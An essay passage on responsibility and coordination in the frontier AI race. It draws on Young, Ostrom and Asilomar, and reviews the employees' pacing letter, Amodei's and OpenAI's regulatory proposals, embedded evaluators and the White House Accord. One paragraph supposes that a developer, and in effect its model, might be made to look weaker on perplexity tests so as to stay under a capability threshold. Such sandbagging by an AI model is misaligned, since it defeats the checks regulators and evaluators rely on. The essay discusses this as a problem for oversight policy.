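Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, took up cases where nobody seems to have done wrong. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't afford anything near her job. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further away, and then can't pay the deposit on a new flat. The landlords and agents she deals with obey the law and mostly treat her decently, yet she may end up homeless.

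Young distinguished two kinds of responsibility. *Liability* falls on people whose past acts caused a harm. Under responsibility through *social connection*, everyone who takes part in a structure that produces injustice shares a duty to help reform it, even if they did nothing blameworthy, and they can fulfil that duty only by acting with others. Young wrote about injustice rather than danger, but a race that exposes billions of people to a risk they never accepted is plausibly both.

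### A chief executive, a researcher and an investor

Nobody can work on every unjust structure, so Young suggested four grounds for deciding how much someone should do about a particular one: their power over it, the privilege they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to draw on groups that can already act together.

A chief executive has a great deal of power, because he can change his company's training schedule and decides what it asks of lawmakers. His privilege is also enormous. At the offer price, the seven founders of Anthropic held shares worth an average of about $21 billion each. His interest is mixed, because he would die in a catastrophe like everyone else but gains more than almost anyone from growth. As for collective ability, fewer than a dozen people run the leading developers, and several of them met at the White House in September 2026.

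A researcher usually has little power alone, unless she is hard to replace. But researchers are well paid, which makes it easier for them to risk their jobs. They have also shown that they can act together, as when OpenAI's staff reversed the dismissal of their chief executive within five days. On Young's view, a researcher who feels powerless should therefore spend less time asking what her resignation would achieve and more time organising her colleagues.

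The investor's case is less obvious. Someone who owns shares in several rival developers loses little when one of them slows down alone, because the others gain. Suppose she has $10 in each of two companies. If one pauses and loses $2 of its value to the other, she still has $20, but if both pause and each loses $2, she has $16. She should therefore be more relaxed about a lone pause than about a common one, while a chief executive has the opposite preference. iFeng's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, puts about 40% of the value of the American stock market down to the prospects of AI. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown, Martin notes. Large investors have both the power and the privilege to support common rules, but their short-term interest lies in opposing them. (In Anthropic's case they also have few votes,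 because the founders hold just over half.)

One objection is that Young is too lenient towards powerful people. She thought that others could criticise people who ignore their forward-looking duty, but should not blame them as they would blame a wrongdoer. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied in her foreword to the book that, as time passes, a neglected duty becomes a past failure. If a chief executive had a duty last year to work for common rules and did nothing, he has now failed in that duty, and it is hard to see why he should escape blame.

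Maeve McKeown makes a related point in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024). She distinguishes structures that nobody could change alone from those that powerful agents could change but don't, and holds the powerful morally responsible for the second kind. This matters for AI because the race has so few participants. Millions of people sustain a housing market and none of them could reform it alone, but if four or five AI developers agreed to support the same law, they would have a fair chance of getting it passed.

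Young replies that blame makes people defensive and encourages everyone else to look for a villain, whose removal would leave the structure in place. The objection still seems right for acts that a leader controls, such as misleading a regulator, ignoring his own company's tests, or lobbying against the rules he says he wants, and Young never meant to abolish liability for them. Her view works better for the pace of the whole industry, which even a blameless leader helps to sustain.

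### When groups restrain themselves

Garrett Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would fail and that only coercion could protect a shared resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered him in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with evidence from villages where herders, fishers and farmers had managed shared resources for generations without relying on a distant government or private ownership.

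One of her examples is Törbel, a Swiss village with a common summer pasture. Since 1517, no villager has been allowed to send more cows there than he could feed through the winter. Everyone could count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money, so he had a good reason to look for them.

The villagers had changed the payoffs, and may have been no more virtuous than Hardin's herders. In Alexander's fish-farm example, a farmer gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, so a $600 fine is enough to stop him if he has an even chance of being caught. If the chance is only one in ten, the fine has to be about $3,000. Good character can help without requiring anyone to resist temptation forever, because people who want the common rule have to propose it, vote for it and pay for the inspector.

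Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features. The table compares five of them with frontier AI.

| Condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Few companies can afford to compete, but some of them are in China |
| Monitoring | Rivals can see releases, but not training or internal use |
| Graduated sanctions, mild at first and heavier for repeat offenders | Developers have no agreed penalties for each other |
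| People bound by the rules can help to change them | Companies have a say, but most people at risk don't |
| Governments let the group make its own rules | Antitrust law may forbid companies to agree on a slower pace |

Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first condition. Monitoring is improving, and governments could impose sanctions. But graduated sanctions work because a community can survive a first offence. A village can fine a man for grazing one extra cow and wait to see whether he does it again. If a developer's first serious offence could be catastrophic, penalties have to come earlier, for offences such as skipping a test or hiding an incident.

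A bigger difference is that AI developers would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. Herders who overgraze ruin their own pasture, so a rule that suits them usually protects the pasture too. AI developers could agree on a rule that made their own lives easier and left everyone else in nearly as much danger as before. Ostrom's villages also had centuries to learn whom they could trust and to correct bad rules, while the developers think they may have only a few years.

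### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a more similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with physical and biological barriers that matched the estimated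 risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

In this case, scientists in a competitive field paused some of their experiments for about seven months without a law requiring it. They were rivals for discoveries and prizes, so the pause is evidence against any general claim that competition overrides conscience. But their payoffs were much closer to an assurance game than those of AI developers are. The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment and left each laboratory with plenty of other work. Nobody had yet sold a product made with the technique (Genentech, the first company built around it, was founded in 1976). One agency paid for much of the research and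 could stop funding anyone who broke the pause. The scientists and their staff would also have been the first people infected by anything that escaped.

Money played some part, since Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the pause. But Berg thought the timing was crucial. In *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists in public institutions to work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Corporate scientists have dominated frontier AI for years. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can coordinate when they have little to lose by holding back, but weaker evidence that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake can do the same.

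### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of the AI companies tried something similar with *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", they said, but "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

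One version lists 1,171 signatories, and the number later passed 1,200. Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei, four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. According to iFeng, Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The letter was therefore closer to a joint statement by staff and management than to a staff revolt.

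The open letter from frontier lab employees supports the premise that many people in the industry would prefer a slower race, but less strongly than the number of signatures suggests. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the organisers for asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, which let people with very different views sign. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, describes his reasons and those of OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who hopes any new institutions won't become sprawling.

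The letter by itself removes none of the argument's premises. If governments built the tools, a developer would no longer have to slow down alone, so the ground lost by slowing down alone would matter less. For now, there is nothing to verify, because the signatories promised nothing. OpenAI's staff got their way in 2023 by threatening to leave, but these employees made no such threat.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, saw the letter's value in creating "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, common knowledge can be enough to move both sides from racing to slowing. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter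 and Meta declined to comment.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei turned the general request into a three-step plan. Developers would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to go slower, and says the steps needn't happen in strict order.

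In November he set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. In summary:

- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
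- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators stop development beyond certain levels of capability until safety has improved to match.

A law like this would address three of the argument's premises. A developer that slowed alone would still lose ground and change little, but nobody covered by the law would be slowing alone. The law would also weaken selection, since a careless company couldn't attract investors by going faster than the law allows. Amodei gives much the same reason for making the rules compulsory. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he says one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. The law wouldn't slow developers outside its jurisdiction, and he wants export controls on chips to slow those in China.

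He prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, but proposes no figures and would leave them to a qualified agency. This is sensible in a draft, although setting the figures is most of the difficulty. Mowshowitz observes that the major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test achieves little unless failing has consequences. The power to block a model would meet this objection in principle, but a regulator would have to use it against companies on which much of the stock market depends.

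The waiting period is the hardest principle to verify. The policy analyst Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries couldn't reliably detect underground tests. Amodei compares his speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles, but satellites could count missiles. This objection is very strong against a speed limit agreed with China but weaker inside the United States, where the law could give inspectors access to the building and to records of what each model has been doing.

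### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's November proposal would limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It would also require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would be *monitorability*, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

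OpenAI's stated aim is to let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", which directly targets the premise that a careful developer loses ground. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman admitted this was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about. Verification would rely largely on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and a developer that wanted to stay under a threshold would have a reason to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. Outsiders would therefore need to examine the model itself.

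Although they are rivals, Amodei and OpenAI both want thresholds tied to capability, and both think companies should accept outside checks. Neither has given a number for the thresholds. The main difference is that Amodei has written down what a regulator should be able to forbid, while OpenAI describes standards that someone still has to turn into rules.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

These plans have gone furthest on embedded evaluators. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level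 access in AI safety push* adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

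Evaluators can provide trustworthy information about how careful a developer is, but they don't change the payoffs of racing. If the developers are in an assurance game, this information may be enough for a rival to slow down too. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, it helps only when it is used to enforce a rule with penalties. Both developers also have to be evaluated, because Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from having METR evaluators work at Anthropic.

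Six people may be too few even for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and anything they didn't reach would go unreviewed. He added that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, and called it a pilot.

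In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf raises a harder problem. The law requires banks to admit supervisors, under threat of heavy fines, whereas AI evaluators are on site only because the company invited them. The evaluators also work near company employees who earn several times as much for similar work. Karpf expects that many evaluators would eventually apply for those jobs, and he compares the arrangement to Enron's with its accountants, Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the company's fraud.

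Anthropic's conditions partly answer this objection. Its evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But these rules can't stop an evaluator from hoping for a future job there. Sacks also complains that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic, Sinha reports.

The more promising remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation may earn less for finding problems, unlike the official in Törbel, who earned more when he caught an offender. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, in an earlier policy framework, proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that no developer could pick the most lenient.

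### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign.

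The accord does not limit how fast anyone builds AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So a developer that slows down alone loses as much ground as before. The accord could at most reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking particular precautions, because a company that pays for audits knows that its main rivals have promised to pay for them too.

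It also leaves verification to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories didn't create a common auditor or agree on a single testing method, so each company can choose a reviewer who then reports to its own board. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

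The accord is weak, but it could still make binding rules easier to pass. Musk's xAI had scored an F on the Future of Life Institute's index, and Zuckerberg had rejected a general slowdown, yet both men signed the same text as Amodei. Companies that have publicly promised outside audits will find it more awkward to argue that a law requiring those audits is unworkable.

### Washington, Beijing and the law

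The American president remains a serious obstacle to anything stronger. During a trip to Ireland in September, Trump rejected calls to slow down and said that the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* reported. Many people who fear Chinese power more than they fear AI would agree. If winning settles everything, giving up even a month of the lead looks reckless. But this reasoning depends on the winner being able to control what they have built, which the people asking for a slowdown doubt. Sinha notes that statements like Trump's amount to assuming the maximum winner's advantage in the Leuven race model, where the fewest agreements make sense.

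China would have to join any agreement that slowed the whole frontier. Amodei thinks the easiest deal would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint rules on testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the move. Beijing has also presented itself as a supporter of international rules. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but neither that proposal nor the hotline commits China to going slower.

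China might refuse because Amodei wants the United States to negotiate a common pace while keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. A speed limit on those terms could look to Beijing like a way of freezing the American lead. Sinha argues that in the Leuven model, a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. If so, the hotline may be more useful than it seems, because evidence of what AI agents have done might change a Chinese official's mind. Export controls could still be useful if this fails, because they give American developers more time to be careful.

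American companies also face antitrust law. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, competitors may not agree to restrain trade, and a private agreement to delay new products would be an obvious target. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

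This strictness has a purpose. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. AI developers who agreed to slow down together might likewise put less pressure on each other to improve their safeguards.

Amodei concedes that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging" without government support. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before giving the public more confidence, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. They can both be right, because companies can usually share safety research and help write technical standards, while a private agreement on a timetable for training runs would be far riskier legally. A law avoids most of the problem, because companies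 that obey the same regulator haven't made a deal with each other.

### Who should write the rules

A law can also serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sinha cites George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which argued that industries usually acquire regulation and operate it for their own benefit. If every model above some level of capability needs a certificate, the companies that already have one gain an advantage over later applicants. The heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI used this argument in August 2026, when they called Trump to object to a proposed self-regulatory body and, by Sinha's account, stopped it.

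Sinha sees a flaw in the theory, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them. This is only partly reassuring, since a company can be out of favour with one department and still influence a bill in Congress. Limiting the law to frontier companies would spare small firms, as Amodei intends, but not the firm about to become the fifth or sixth frontier developer.

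Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the stock-market listing. He argues that it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, even when its leaders have good intentions. Critics said something similar about Asilomar, where scientists chose laboratory safety as the subject and left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda.

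Karpf was writing in September, and Amodei addressed part of his complaint in the November essay, where he rejects relying on self-regulation alone and asks for a regulator that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. But he still proposes the principles himself, and his company has shared a draft bill with Congress. Lawmakers need what the companies know about their models, so excluding the companies altogether would probably produce worse rules. Lawmakers could get much of that information by requiring companies to report incidents and open their records. They could then leave the drafting to people with no financial stake in the result. A leader who wants binding rules could show it by handing over that evidence and supporting a law his own company didn't write.
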